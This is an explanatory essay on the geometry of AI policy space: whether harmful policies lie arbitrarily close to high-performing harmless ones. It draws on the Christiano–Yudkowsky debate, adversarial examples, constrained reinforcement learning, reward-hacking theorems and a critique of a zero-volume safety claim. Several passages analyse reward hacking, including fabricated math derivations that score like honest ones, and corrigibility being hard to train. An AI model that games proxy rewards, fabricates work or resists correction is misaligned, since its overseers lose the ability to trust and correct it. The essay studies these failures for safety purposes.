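# Are acceptable and unacceptable behaviors finely interleaved near high-performing policies?

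## What the question asks and how closeness is measured

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to select an action in each situation. A chess program's policy maps a board position to a move, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to a probability for each possible next word. In current systems the policy is nearly always a neural network, whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers train a policy by scoring its behavior with a number called the reward and adjusting the weights to raise the average reward. Because the reward is averaged, a policy can get nearly all the reward available and still do serious harm in one situation out of a million.

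People who work on AI safety want policies that score well and never do that kind of harm. How hard such policies are to find and recognize depends partly on where they lie in the space of possible policies, where similar policies are near one another. Among policies that score almost as well as any policy can, the harmless ones might fill a solid block with clear room around it. Then a training method that reaches the block will stay there through small disturbances, and a tester who finds one harmless policy learns something about its neighbors. Or harmful policies might sit among the harmless ones at every scale, so that even the smallest change to a harmless policy could produce a dangerous one. Which arrangement is right depends on what "similar" means and on what counts as harmless.

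### Reward and acceptability

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the standard definitions. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. The policy's return, J(π, R), is the reward it collects on average over time, with each step counting slightly less than the one before. A high-performing policy is one whose return is within a small stated amount of the best achievable.

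The term "acceptable" comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger reports two conditions that Christiano places on it. First, people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, demanding acceptable behavior at all times "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder". Any notion of acceptability that meets both conditions will do.

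The first condition fails if "acceptable" covers so much that a model can stay acceptable, score well and still ruin its owners, and the second fails if it covers so little that keeping a model acceptable is harder than the task it was meant to do. Hubinger defines the term broadly, counting honest mistakes as acceptable, as well as models that do nothing of interest. A network with random weights, which outputs noise, is therefore probably acceptable. Acceptable policies are easy to find in general, and the difficulty concerns those that earn close to the highest reward.

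The word "always" also has two senses. In the strict sense, an acceptable policy never does anything that an overseer would judge catastrophic, on any input. In the tolerant sense, it may do so, but only at a rate below a set limit. Christiano aims at the strict sense because he has in mind failures from which nobody could recover, even if they happened in a laboratory. But he expects randomness inside a model to leave some probability of bad behavior on any given input, and he expects developers to need a further safeguard, such as combining several models. A language model that samples its words gives almost every string of words some probability, however small, so nearly all such models would be unacceptable if the strict sense were read literally.

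### The second condition and the dispute over squiggles

Christiano's first condition is close to a definition. His second is a hypothesis about what the space of policies looks like. He states it in terms of something one could in principle measure, which is how much bigger a model has to be to behave well on all inputs as well as solve its task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that aligning advanced AI is very hard, expected the bet to fail. He explained why in 2018, in comments on a FAQ about Christiano's research agenda. The agenda depends in part on adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers then train the model on them. Yudkowsky argued that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, produces a function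 that mostly does what its users wanted but has "weird squiggles" around ordinary inputs. His evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a model mislabel them, though they still look typical of the training data. He thought that no amount of computing power available to a real project would smooth the squiggles away. He also thought that a system would run into them in use, because optimizing hard for a goal routinely produces unusual inputs and outputs.

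Yudkowsky's second reason concerns corrigibility, which acceptability might include. Corrigibility is roughly a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down, and he thinks this kind of deference is unnatural for a capable mind. He compares it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and reasons well about everything else. Such a mind could exist, but training on labeled examples would be very unlikely to produce it. If he is right, the second condition fails for corrigibility even if the space of policies has no fine structure.

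Christiano answered that he did not really know what "squiggles" meant. He said that when a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data, developers can train on those inputs too, and repeat. He granted that this does not help with failures so bad that even a tiny number is too many. For those, he proposed leaving "an extremely wide safety margin" around the intended behavior instead of trying to reproduce a complicated boundary exactly. Developers could then optimize within the large space of models that satisfy some easy property on every input. His best guess about adversarial examples was that classifying all slightly altered images correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably succeed. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Experiments on image classifiers can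 test this part of their disagreement.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that networks at the time had bad inputs close to good ones. Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent produces this at any affordable network size, while Christiano thinks it may happen because the networks were too small and trained on too little data. On the broader question of whether alignment is one of the tasks that scale well, Christiano put the chance at more than one in three and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't.

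Another commenter objected to the wide margin for a different reason. If the AI is helping with something as big as preventing nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is no longer a separate and easy part of the job, because many small decisions that are bad in the same way can add up to a disaster even if none of them looks like one. In the same exchange, Christiano said he wanted to rule out one class of failures, those he regards as failures of alignment, and left other kinds of trouble to other methods. This keeps the wide margin plausible but gives "acceptable" a narrower meaning.

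In a separate discussion about proving that a model behaves well on all inputs, Christiano suggested that such proofs might add little overhead to training when the property in question is easy to satisfy. One of his examples of an easy property was one that "holds for some model near any given model". Taken literally, this describes a favorable kind of interleaving. If an acceptable model lies near every model, then one lies near every high-performing model, and a small adjustment could make a high-performing model acceptable with a small loss of reward.

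Closeness can also make models harder to check. If an unacceptable model lies near every acceptable one, a clean test result is little evidence that the model will still be acceptable after a minor update or after someone rounds its weights to save memory. Two models may also agree on every test anyone has run and still differ in the one respect that matters. A nearby acceptable policy reduces the training needed, provided gradient descent can find it. Whether an unacceptable policy is also nearby is a separate question, and a developer would like to have the first without the second.

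### Four distances

"Near" has at least four meanings in this field, and a result in one of them need not carry over to the others.

The simplest measure of closeness is the distance between inputs, with the policy held fixed. For images, researchers often take the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels; for text, they might count altered words. They want to know the margin, which is the distance from an ordinary input to the nearest one on which the policy fails.

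Distance between weights compares two networks as lists of numbers. It suits questions about further training, rounding and hardware noise, but a large distance doesn't always mean different behavior. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, can change the list of weights a great deal while the network computes exactly the same function. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025), which studies how training outcomes depend on the starting weights, addresses this by using two measures. One is where in weight space training ends, and the other is how often two trained networks give different predictions for the same input.

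Distance between output distributions ignores weights and compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀ in state s, it is

KL = Σ π(a | s) · ln [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

with the sum running over all actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat. Developers who train language models from human feedback routinely subtract a KL penalty from the reward, to keep the new model close to the one they started from.

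The fourth distance compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the long-run frequency with which it takes action a in state s, again with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the return is the reward averaged over these frequencies, J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), so two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure have nearly the same return for any reward that stays within fixed bounds. This also holds for a "reward" that counts catastrophes, so a small change in occupancy changes the rate of catastrophes only slightly.

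Closeness in output distributions gives no such assurance, because small differences in action can add up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to give. They trained the policy on a reward that prioritizes saving money on insulin. The resulting policy was slightly more likely than the original to give a little less insulin, and the two policies' action probabilities looked similar. Yet the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

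For example, suppose one policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The KL divergence of the second from the first is only about 0.0014 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the first policy has about a 10% chance of having made the mistake, and the second has about a 63% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the two distances are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer. They differ when a model acts over many turns or uses tools.

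A few results connect one measure of distance to another. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) connects changes in weights to changes in inputs. If a network's first layer can produce every possible output, then any change to that layer's weights alters its output in the same way as some change to the input. A model that breaks under a change to those weights therefore also breaks under some change to its input. This connection is limited because the size of the matching input change depends on how strongly the layer amplifies its input, and because in a language model the altered input may not correspond to any actual words.

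### Three shapes of boundary

For a given distance measure, acceptable and unacceptable policies can be arranged in roughly three ways. There may be a gap, where every acceptable policy that performs well has a margin of at least some usable size, and the policies between it and the unacceptable high performers earn less reward. A smooth surface may separate the two kinds, so that most policies have some margin and only those beside the surface have almost none. Or the two kinds may be finely interleaved, so that every neighborhood of an acceptable policy, however small, also contains a substantial share of unacceptable ones.

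An example shows that the third shape is possible. Take a line segment of length 1 and cut a piece of length 1/4 out of the middle. Then cut a piece of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining parts, a piece of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four parts after that, and so on forever. The removed pieces add up to 1/2, so half of the original length remains, but none of it forms an unbroken stretch. Every remaining point has removed pieces of positive length arbitrarily close to it.

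Mathematicians call such an object a fat fractal, and the same structure appears in dynamical systems. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Ly and Gong formally define a basin as riddled if every ball around every point in it, however small, contains a positive volume of points that lead somewhere else. An ordinary "skinny" fractal boundary may be crinkled at every scale, but it takes up no volume, and almost every starting point has a small neighborhood whose points all end up in the same place.

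Riddling can be one-sided. In the line segment, each surviving point has removed points next to it, but a point inside a removed piece has only removed points around it. When two basins riddle each other, they are called "intermingled". If unacceptable policies riddle the acceptable ones, checking is hard. Training gets the easy nearby fix that Christiano had in mind only if acceptable policies are also scattered among all the unacceptable ones.

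To measure where a real system falls between these shapes, one can pick a starting point at random, change it at random by an amount of size ε, and record how often the outcome differs. Call that frequency f(ε). If there is a gap, f(ε) is zero for every ε smaller than the gap. If the boundary is smooth, only points within about ε of the surface are at risk, and they fill a thin layer whose volume is proportional to ε, so halving ε halves f(ε). Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983), working on physical systems with several possible final states, defined an exponent that covers the remaining cases as well:

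f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

The uncertainty exponent φ equals N − D, where D is the fractal dimension of the boundary and N is the dimension of the space. A smooth boundary has dimension N − 1, so φ = 1, while a boundary so crinkled that it nearly fills the space has a dimension close to N, so φ is close to 0.

Halving the risk f(ε) requires dividing ε, the size of the change, by 2^(1/φ), which is 2 when φ = 1 but about 5,800 when φ = 0.08. At φ = 0.08, even a change a million times smaller would leave a third of the original risk. Ly and Gong measured φ = 0.08 on a toy network with four weights. Even there, the risk must fall as ε shrinks, because a theorem of Henri Lebesgue implies that around almost every point of such a set, the share of points outside the set approaches zero. Interleaving is "fine" in practice when that share stays substantial at every scale anyone can reach.

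Riddled basins are suggestive for AI safety, but they are defined without reference to harm. The points in such a basin are a network's weights before training, and the outcome is where training ends. Two runs that start from almost identical weights may end in different places, and both trained models may still be acceptable by a comfortable margin. Interleaved starting points make training hard to reproduce, but determining whether trained policies are interleaved with respect to harm requires separate evidence.

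### Random steps and chosen steps

The frequency f(ε) describes random changes, but many real changes are not random. An attacker searches for a change that makes the model fail, and so does an optimizer if failure is rewarded. Random-direction closeness is the chance that a random change of a given size turns acceptable behavior into unacceptable behavior. Worst-direction closeness is the size of the smallest deliberately chosen change that does so. In two or three dimensions, the two measures usually give similar pictures of how close the boundary is. In thousands of dimensions, a small chosen change can cross even a flat boundary that random changes of the same size almost never cross.

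Suppose a policy behaves acceptably at some point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and failure begins beyond a flat boundary 5 units away. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension has a typical length of √10,000 = 100, which is 20 times the distance to the boundary, but it moves the point across the boundary with a probability of only about 3 in 10 million. This is because only movement at right angles to the boundary affects whether the point crosses, and the noise typically moves the point about 1 unit in that direction, either toward the boundary or away from it. Crossing requires a move of at least 5 standard deviations toward the boundary. A step of length 5 aimed straight at the boundary reaches it, while a random step of the same length would typically cover only about one hundredth of the distance.

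Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general formula. If noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension crosses a flat boundary with probability μ, the boundary lies at distance

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The number of dimensions n does not appear in the formula, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n. More dimensions therefore leave the boundary where it was and make the noise longer. In a million dimensions the noise in the example would have a length of 1,000, and the chosen step would still need a length of 5.

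Ford and colleagues work through an example with n = 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small color image. Noise with σ = 0.1 then has a length of about 5.5. If that noise makes a classifier with a flat boundary fail 1% of the time, the nearest failure is only 0.23 away.

For a given failure rate, no boundary shape keeps failures farther from the median noisy point than a flat boundary does. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result that Ford and colleagues apply. If noise lands in a failure region with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy points lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of that region, whatever its shape. In the 10,000-dimensional example, if failures occur 3 times in 10 million, the median noisy point is within 5 units of a failure, while the noise has moved it 100 units.

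A flat boundary is smooth, with φ = 1, but anyone who picks the direction can still easily reach a failure. Adversarial examples alone are therefore weak evidence of fine interleaving, since they would occur without Yudkowsky's squiggles. The example also separates the two senses of "acceptable". An overseer who tolerates one failure per million noisy trials would accept this policy, but one who tolerates none would reject it however faint the noise, because bell-curve noise of any strength has some chance of crossing the boundary.

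The same distinction applies to weights. Chen and colleagues move a language model's weights in a random direction and score its abilities and its refusals of harmful requests along the way, which gives what they call the "most-case" landscape. For the "worst-case" landscape, they use an optimizer to find the direction that does the most damage, keeping the step length the same so the two can be compared. Rounding errors and hardware faults should resemble the random direction, while sabotage should resemble the worst-case one. Ordinary further training is harder to classify because its direction depends on the training data, for reasons that may have nothing to do with harm. Chen and colleagues expect it to fall between the two extremes.

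## What can be proved about the space of policies

Some parts of the question have exact answers, and the simplest takes a few lines of arithmetic. The answers depend on whether one uses the strict or the tolerant sense of "acceptable", and on whether one describes a policy by its behavior or by its weights.

### Mixing in a catastrophe

Take a policy that performs well and never does harm, and another that causes a catastrophe in every episode, where an episode is one complete run of the task. Now build a new policy that tosses a weighted coin before each episode. With probability ε it follows the harmful policy, and otherwise it follows the good one. Its expected reward is

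(1 − ε) · J(good) + ε · J(harmful),

so it loses at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Its occupancy measure is the same weighted average of the two original ones, and it moves toward the good policy's as ε shrinks. Since ε can be any positive number, every good policy has unacceptable policies arbitrarily close to it in the strict sense.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is one in a million. The average reward then falls by at most 0.000001, which no ordinary test would detect. But over a million episodes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A service that handles a million conversations a day would run that risk every day.

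KL divergence gives a less tidy answer because it depends on direction. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on training under hard safety limits, proves that the divergence of a policy from its mixture with another policy goes to zero as the other policy's weight does. Developers usually penalize the opposite direction, the divergence of the new policy from the old one. If the old policy gives a catastrophic action a probability of exactly zero, this divergence is infinite for any mixture that includes the action, so a strictly harmless policy has an unlimited margin by this measure. This hardly helps with language models, since they give almost every string some probability. If a model produces a certain disastrous answer once in 10¹² tries, an otherwise identical model that produces it once in a million tries diverges from the original by only about 0.000013 nats.

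The bound on lost reward assumes that rewards have a highest and a lowest value. Without such limits, a tiny mixture can even raise the measured return. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves this for policies with heavy-tailed returns, meaning the chance of a return above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any such policy, and any choice of target return and KL limit, there is another policy whose average return is above the target and whose KL divergence from the first is below the limit. This second policy moves a tiny amount of probability onto episodes with enormous returns. For example, suppose the chance of a return above t is 1/t² for t above 1, so the average return is 2. Raising the chance of a return above one billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million lifts the average above 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats over the whole episode. If the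 enormous returns come from errors in the reward, a KL penalty will not keep the policy away from them.

The interleaving in the mixture argument comes from simple geometry. Policies that are harmless in the strict sense form a flat face of the space of policies, like the floor of a room, and nearly every point close to the floor is above it. Unacceptable policies therefore fill almost all of any neighborhood of a harmless one. This meets the definition of fine interleaving, but the boundary is not intricate, and the closest unacceptable policies do harm very rarely. The argument also gives no reason to expect training to produce such a mixture.

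### A limit on the rate of harm

Now suppose an overseer accepts any policy whose harm rate is at most δ. Let c(s, a) be 1 if taking action a in state s does harm and 0 otherwise. With occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1, the harm rate is

H(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a).

H is linear in μ, so the condition H ≤ δ selects a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) notes from earlier work that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. A flat boundary divides a convex set into convex pieces, so the acceptable policies form one convex set and the unacceptable policies form another. Requiring a return close to the best achievable adds a second flat boundary, so the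 acceptable high performers also form a convex set and are not interleaved with the unacceptable ones at any scale.

With a nonzero limit δ on the harm rate, mixing in an always-harmful policy can still make an acceptable policy unacceptable, but only if its weight ε is large enough. If a policy does harm in 0.2% of episodes and the limit is 1%, the mixture's harm rate is 0.002 · (1 − ε) + ε, which reaches the limit at ε ≈ 0.8%. In general, if the original policy has harm rate h, the mixture stays within the limit up to a weight of (δ − h)/(1 − h), which is never more than δ. So wherever an always-harmful policy exists, a limit of one in a million leaves a margin of at most one in a million in the worst direction. At δ = 0, the block of acceptable policies shrinks to the flat face of strictly harmless ones.

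Whether the best acceptable policies stay any distance below the harm limit depends on how much reward harmful actions bring. Consider a single choice between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 2 that always does harm. A policy is the probability p of taking the risky action, so its expected reward is 1 + p and its harm rate is p. If the harm rate may not exceed 1%, the best acceptable policy has p = 0.01 and an expected reward of 1.01. It is exactly at the limit, so any increase in p makes it unacceptable. It also has to randomize. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes that some deterministic policy is always optimal without a constraint, while the optimum under a constraint may be stochastic. If policies cannot randomize, only p = 0 and p = 1 remain, and the set of policies is no longer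 convex. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that this loss of convexity is general for deterministic policies.

An overseer who wants more room can choose p = 0.005, which lowers the reward by 0.005. That is a small loss here, but the best achievable reward without any limit is 2, and every acceptable policy falls at least 0.99 short of it. If "high-performing" means close to 2, no acceptable policy qualifies, so the question of what lies near one doesn't arise. It arises only where a policy can both be harmless and perform well.

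Suppose instead that the risky action gives a reward of 0.5. The expected reward is now 1 − 0.5p, so the best policy has p = 0. The limit does not bind, which means that removing it would leave the best policy unchanged. Policies with p above 0.01 are unacceptable, and they all have an expected reward below 0.995. Every policy within 0.005 of the best reward is therefore acceptable, and this gap means that a developer could confirm that a policy is acceptable by measuring its reward alone.

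### From behavior to weights

Developers adjust occupancy measures only indirectly, by changing the weights that set the probability of each action in each state. Averaging action probabilities is different from averaging occupancy measures. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent in a hallway that can go left or right. Tossing one coin to choose between "always left" and "always right" gives an agent that keeps to one direction, while averaging the action probabilities gives an agent that chooses again at every step.

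Suppose an agent must get around an obstacle in two steps, and it crashes if it goes left once and right once. Always going left is harmless, as is always going right, or tossing a coin once and following the result for both steps. But an agent that goes left with probability q at each step crashes with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is one half. To keep the crash probability under 1%, q must be below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%, so the acceptable policies form two pieces separated by a wide unacceptable range. If the agent can see which way it went first, it can learn to repeat that step, and the two pieces are then connected through acceptable policies. Whether the acceptable policies are connected therefore depends on what the network can observe and represent.

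The set of acceptable weights can also fail to be convex in a more direct way. A network with two hidden neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the neurons gives a second version with the same output. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 in one version and −1 and 1 in the other, as are the outgoing weights. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every input. If x were the braking force a car needed, both original networks would brake correctly, but their average would never brake.

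Losing convexity doesn't in itself produce fine interleaving. In a typical network that samples its actions, small changes in the weights make small changes in the action probabilities, and Paternain and colleagues bound the effect of those changes. If two policies' action probabilities differ by a total of at most ε in every state, their occupancy measures differ by a total of at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts each later step. At γ = 0.99, a policy whose harm rate is half a percentage point under the limit will remain acceptable if its action probabilities change by a total of no more than 0.00005 in each state. Because this margin is small but positive, every policy strictly below the limit has a neighborhood in weight space in which all policies are acceptable, which rules out a riddled set of acceptable policies in the tolerant sense.

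The riddled basins that Ly and Gong found do not conflict with this, because they concern where training ends up. Each training step in their four-weight model is a continuous function of the weights, but the limit of infinitely many steps can change abruptly when the starting weights change slightly.

Continuity guarantees some margin but puts no lower bound on its size. A network would satisfy every condition in the argument above even if its harm rate rose and fell between 0.5% and 1.5% each time one weight changed by a millionth. For an engineer who rounds weights to four decimal places, that would be as bad as true interleaving. Yudkowsky's squiggles are compatible with all of these proofs, and only measurements on real networks can show how steeply the harm rate changes.

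### Imperfect rewards

The analysis so far assumes that somebody can write down what counts as harm. Training normally uses a proxy reward that captures only part of what people want. Skalse and colleagues ask when raising the proxy can lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

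J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair of reward functions is unhackable. A pair is unhackable in an uninteresting way if one reward is trivial, giving all the policies the same value, or if the two rewards are equivalent, ranking all the policies in the same order. The theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, these are the only unhackable pairs. An open set here is a region with some room in every direction, so that one can change any action probability slightly, up or down, and remain inside.

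In the paper's example, a cleaning robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. The proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. A list that scores higher on the proxy includes at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which offsets the loss of the kitchen if the list leaves it out.

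Now let the robot choose the probability of cleaning each room. One policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 99.9% of the time, for a proxy reward of 1.999 and a true reward of 2.999. Another always cleans the attic and the bedroom and never the kitchen, for 2 on both. Switching from the first to the second gains 0.001 in proxy reward and loses 0.999 in true reward. Both policies are within 0.001 of the best possible proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is not peculiar to the example. Their theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some positive amount of the best, because that set also contains an open set.

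The proof uses the fact that reward is linear in the occupancy measure. At any point inside an open region, the policies with the same proxy reward lie on a flat surface, and so do those with the same true reward. If the two surfaces differ, they cross and leave a wedge of directions in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. Because the region has room in every direction, a small enough step into the wedge stays inside the region. There is no wedge only if the surfaces coincide and both rewards rise on the same side, which makes the two rewards equivalent.

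The angle θ between the two reward vectors determines how wide the wedge is. A random step that raises the proxy lowers the true reward with probability θ/180°. For the cleaning robot, θ is about 35°, so this happens roughly one time in five, as long as none of the three probabilities is at 0 or 1. The angle is the same at every scale, and a flat surface separates the good steps from the bad ones. So the theorem implies that every small region contains misranked pairs, but not that the boundary between better and worse policies is intricate.

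The theorem applies to catastrophes if the true reward is minus the number of catastrophes and the proxy is the reward for doing the task. Unless the task reward ranks policies exactly by safety, some high-performing policy scores higher than a safer high-performing policy. The difference in danger may be slight, because two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure have nearly the same rate of catastrophes. The robot's large loss came from policies that were close in proxy reward but far apart in behavior, and the theorem does not limit how far apart such policies can be.

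Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A single misranked pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if the difference is negligible or no training method would ever move from one policy to the other. They add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest ignoring pairs whose true rewards differ by less than some threshold, or weighting pairs by how likely an optimizer is to encounter them.

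The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is not hackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. A network stored on a computer has only finitely many possible settings, so in principle the theorem does not apply to it either. But the result for finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the proxy a developer is using is unhackable. Even among fixed lists of rooms, for example, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable.

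### How far the best policy can jump

Closeness between rewards also matters, because developers revise rewards and a slight revision can change which policy is best. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the value of each action under the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. If no single-step reward changes by more than d, no action's value changes by more than d/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best policy also changes smoothly, provided that every state has exactly one best action and still does after any small change in the reward. If two actions tie for best, the policy can jump.

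Suppose a policy chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 1 + x. With no limit on harm, the best policy never takes the risky action when x is below zero and always takes it when x is above zero. Raising x from −0.001 to 0.001 therefore raises the best policy's harm rate from 0 to 100%, but raises the best achievable reward only from 1 to 1.001. A 1% limit on the harm rate would reduce the jump to one percentage point.

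Xu proves that such a jump is possible at any tie between finitely many actions. Xu slightly raises the value of one tied action and works backward to a reward function that would produce the new values. Raising the value by ε requires changing the reward by at most ε(1 + γ), so an arbitrarily small change can break the tie in favor of any of the tied actions. A policy that splits its choice evenly among the best actions still jumps. If m actions tie and a small change makes one of them the only best action, the policy moves a share (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is at least half.

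Xu argues that ties should be common in language models because many continuations of a text are equally valid. If a reward checks only the final answer to a math problem, an honest derivation and a fabricated one with the same answer tie exactly. A small bonus or penalty added for another purpose could then break the tie.

Xu's theorem is about distance between rewards and does not show that acceptable and unacceptable policies are interleaved. A small change in reward can make the optimum jump between two policies that are as different as policies get. Rewards that favor harm do lie next to rewards that favor safety, but the boundary between them is simple: the two actions have equal value there. In the convex set of occupancy measures, the optimum moves from one corner to another as the reward changes, and at the tie every point on the edge between those corners is equally good. The theorem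 also concerns only exactly optimal policies. Training that starts from a particular model and stops early may never make the jump, and a KL penalty will favor whichever of the tied policies is nearest to the starting model.

Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, restores smoothness. With a bonus of strength α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value. Xu proves that a change of d in the reward then shifts at most d/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. This sacrifices some reward, and a smooth policy can still be unacceptable. With α = 0.1 and x = 0.001, the policy takes the risky action just over 50% of the time. The safe action would have to be worth about 0.46 more than the risky one to bring that below 1%, and no finite difference would bring it to zero.

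### The claim that safe policies have zero volume

All of these results leave room for acceptable policies. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that there is none. Yao's theorem concerns ReLU networks, which are built from units that output max(0, z), and it holds that the weights of "robustly ε-safe" policies have Lebesgue measure zero, or no volume. If that were true, a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being safe. Yao infers that finding a safe one by sampling would take a computer larger than the known universe. (Yao's claim that verifying safety is computationally intractable is a separate matter.)

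In the appendix proof, Yao defines a safety margin M(w), the shortest distance from any possible input to the network's decision boundary, and counts a network with weights w as safe if M(w) ≥ ε. Yao assumes that the safe set has positive volume. By Lebesgue's density theorem, almost every point of the set is then a density point, meaning that the safe share of a ball around it approaches 100% as the ball shrinks. Yao takes a density point and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. This is supposed to produce an unsafe network in every ball around the point, however small, and so to contradict the assumption.

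This step of the argument fails for any network whose margin exceeds the threshold. Yao states that the margin varies continuously with the weights, so if a network has a margin of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, all sufficiently close networks also have margins above 0.1. Moving downhill will eventually reach an unsafe network, but only after some minimum distance. The networks with M(w) > ε therefore form an open set, and a nonempty open set has positive volume. Yao's premise thus implies the opposite conclusion whenever even one network exceeds the threshold.

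Such networks are easy to find. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and does harm when wx + b > 0. If w is between −1 and 1 and b is between −3 and −2, the decision boundary is more than 1 unit away from every possible input, or doesn't exist when w = 0. These weights make up 1/18, or nearly 6%, of those with w and b between −3 and 3. The networks are useless because they give the same answer to every input, but Yao's theorem still covers them.

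A second error would remain even if every ball did contain an unsafe network. A density point requires the safe share of the ball to approach 100% as the ball shrinks, and isolated unsafe points can't prevent that because they take up no volume. An unsafe point in every ball would show only that the safe set has no interior, meaning it contains no complete ball. A set without interior can still have positive volume, like the line segment with ever smaller pieces cut out of it. Riddled basins also have positive volume but no interior, both in Ly and Gong's four-weight model and in the ecological model that *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) describes.

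Yao's simulation also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the 1% threshold. If the set of acceptable policies had no volume, we would expect none. At the observed rate, a random search would need about 270 tries on average to find an acceptable policy. The share could be far smaller in a large network, but a small share has different consequences from a share of zero, because training does not search at random and may find policies that are rare.

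Yao's extension of the result from perfect safety to small error rates gets a set inclusion backwards. It treats the policies with an error of at most ε as a subset of those with an error of at most δ, where δ is the smaller number, but every policy with an error below 1% also has an error below 2%. The same part of the appendix assumes that the error varies continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, if there is even one perfectly safe network in the interior of the weight space, the networks with error below any positive ε have positive volume.

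Yao also argues that training will never reach the safe set, because a typical smooth path misses a sufficiently thin set. This requires the safe set's dimension to be more than one lower than that of the whole space, which Yao takes as an axiom. Zero volume isn't enough to guarantee this, since an infinitely thin wall across a room has no volume but a path can easily cross it. Training is also not a typical path. A ball rolling down the side of a bowl settles at the lowest point, even though a typical path across the bowl would miss it.

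The counting argument in the same paper is sounder at its core. There are 2^(2^m) possible yes-or-no functions on inputs of m bits, so if only one of them is safe, its share is tiny, at 1 in 65,536 for m = 4. But safety rarely fixes the answer to every input. If it rules out one answer on just 2 of the 16 inputs, a quarter of the functions are safe. Each input on which safety rules out one answer halves the share, so the share can become extremely small while remaining above zero.

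In a plain-language summary, Yao attributes the zero volume to a safety rule that depends on context missing from the training data, and says that one such "unlearnable" rule is enough. The proof in the appendix doesn't use this premise, and the premise's effect depends on where the context is missing.

Suppose a policy must choose between two actions and cannot observe the context, even when deployed. The first action does harm in 0.5% of cases and the second in the other 99.5%. No policy is then completely harmless, so the safe set is empty because the policy lacks information rather than because of any interleaving. If harm is allowed in up to 1% of cases, however, any policy that takes the first action at least 99.5% of the time is acceptable, and the set of these policies has positive volume. A policy that can also ask a question first or decline to act may be able to avoid harm altogether.

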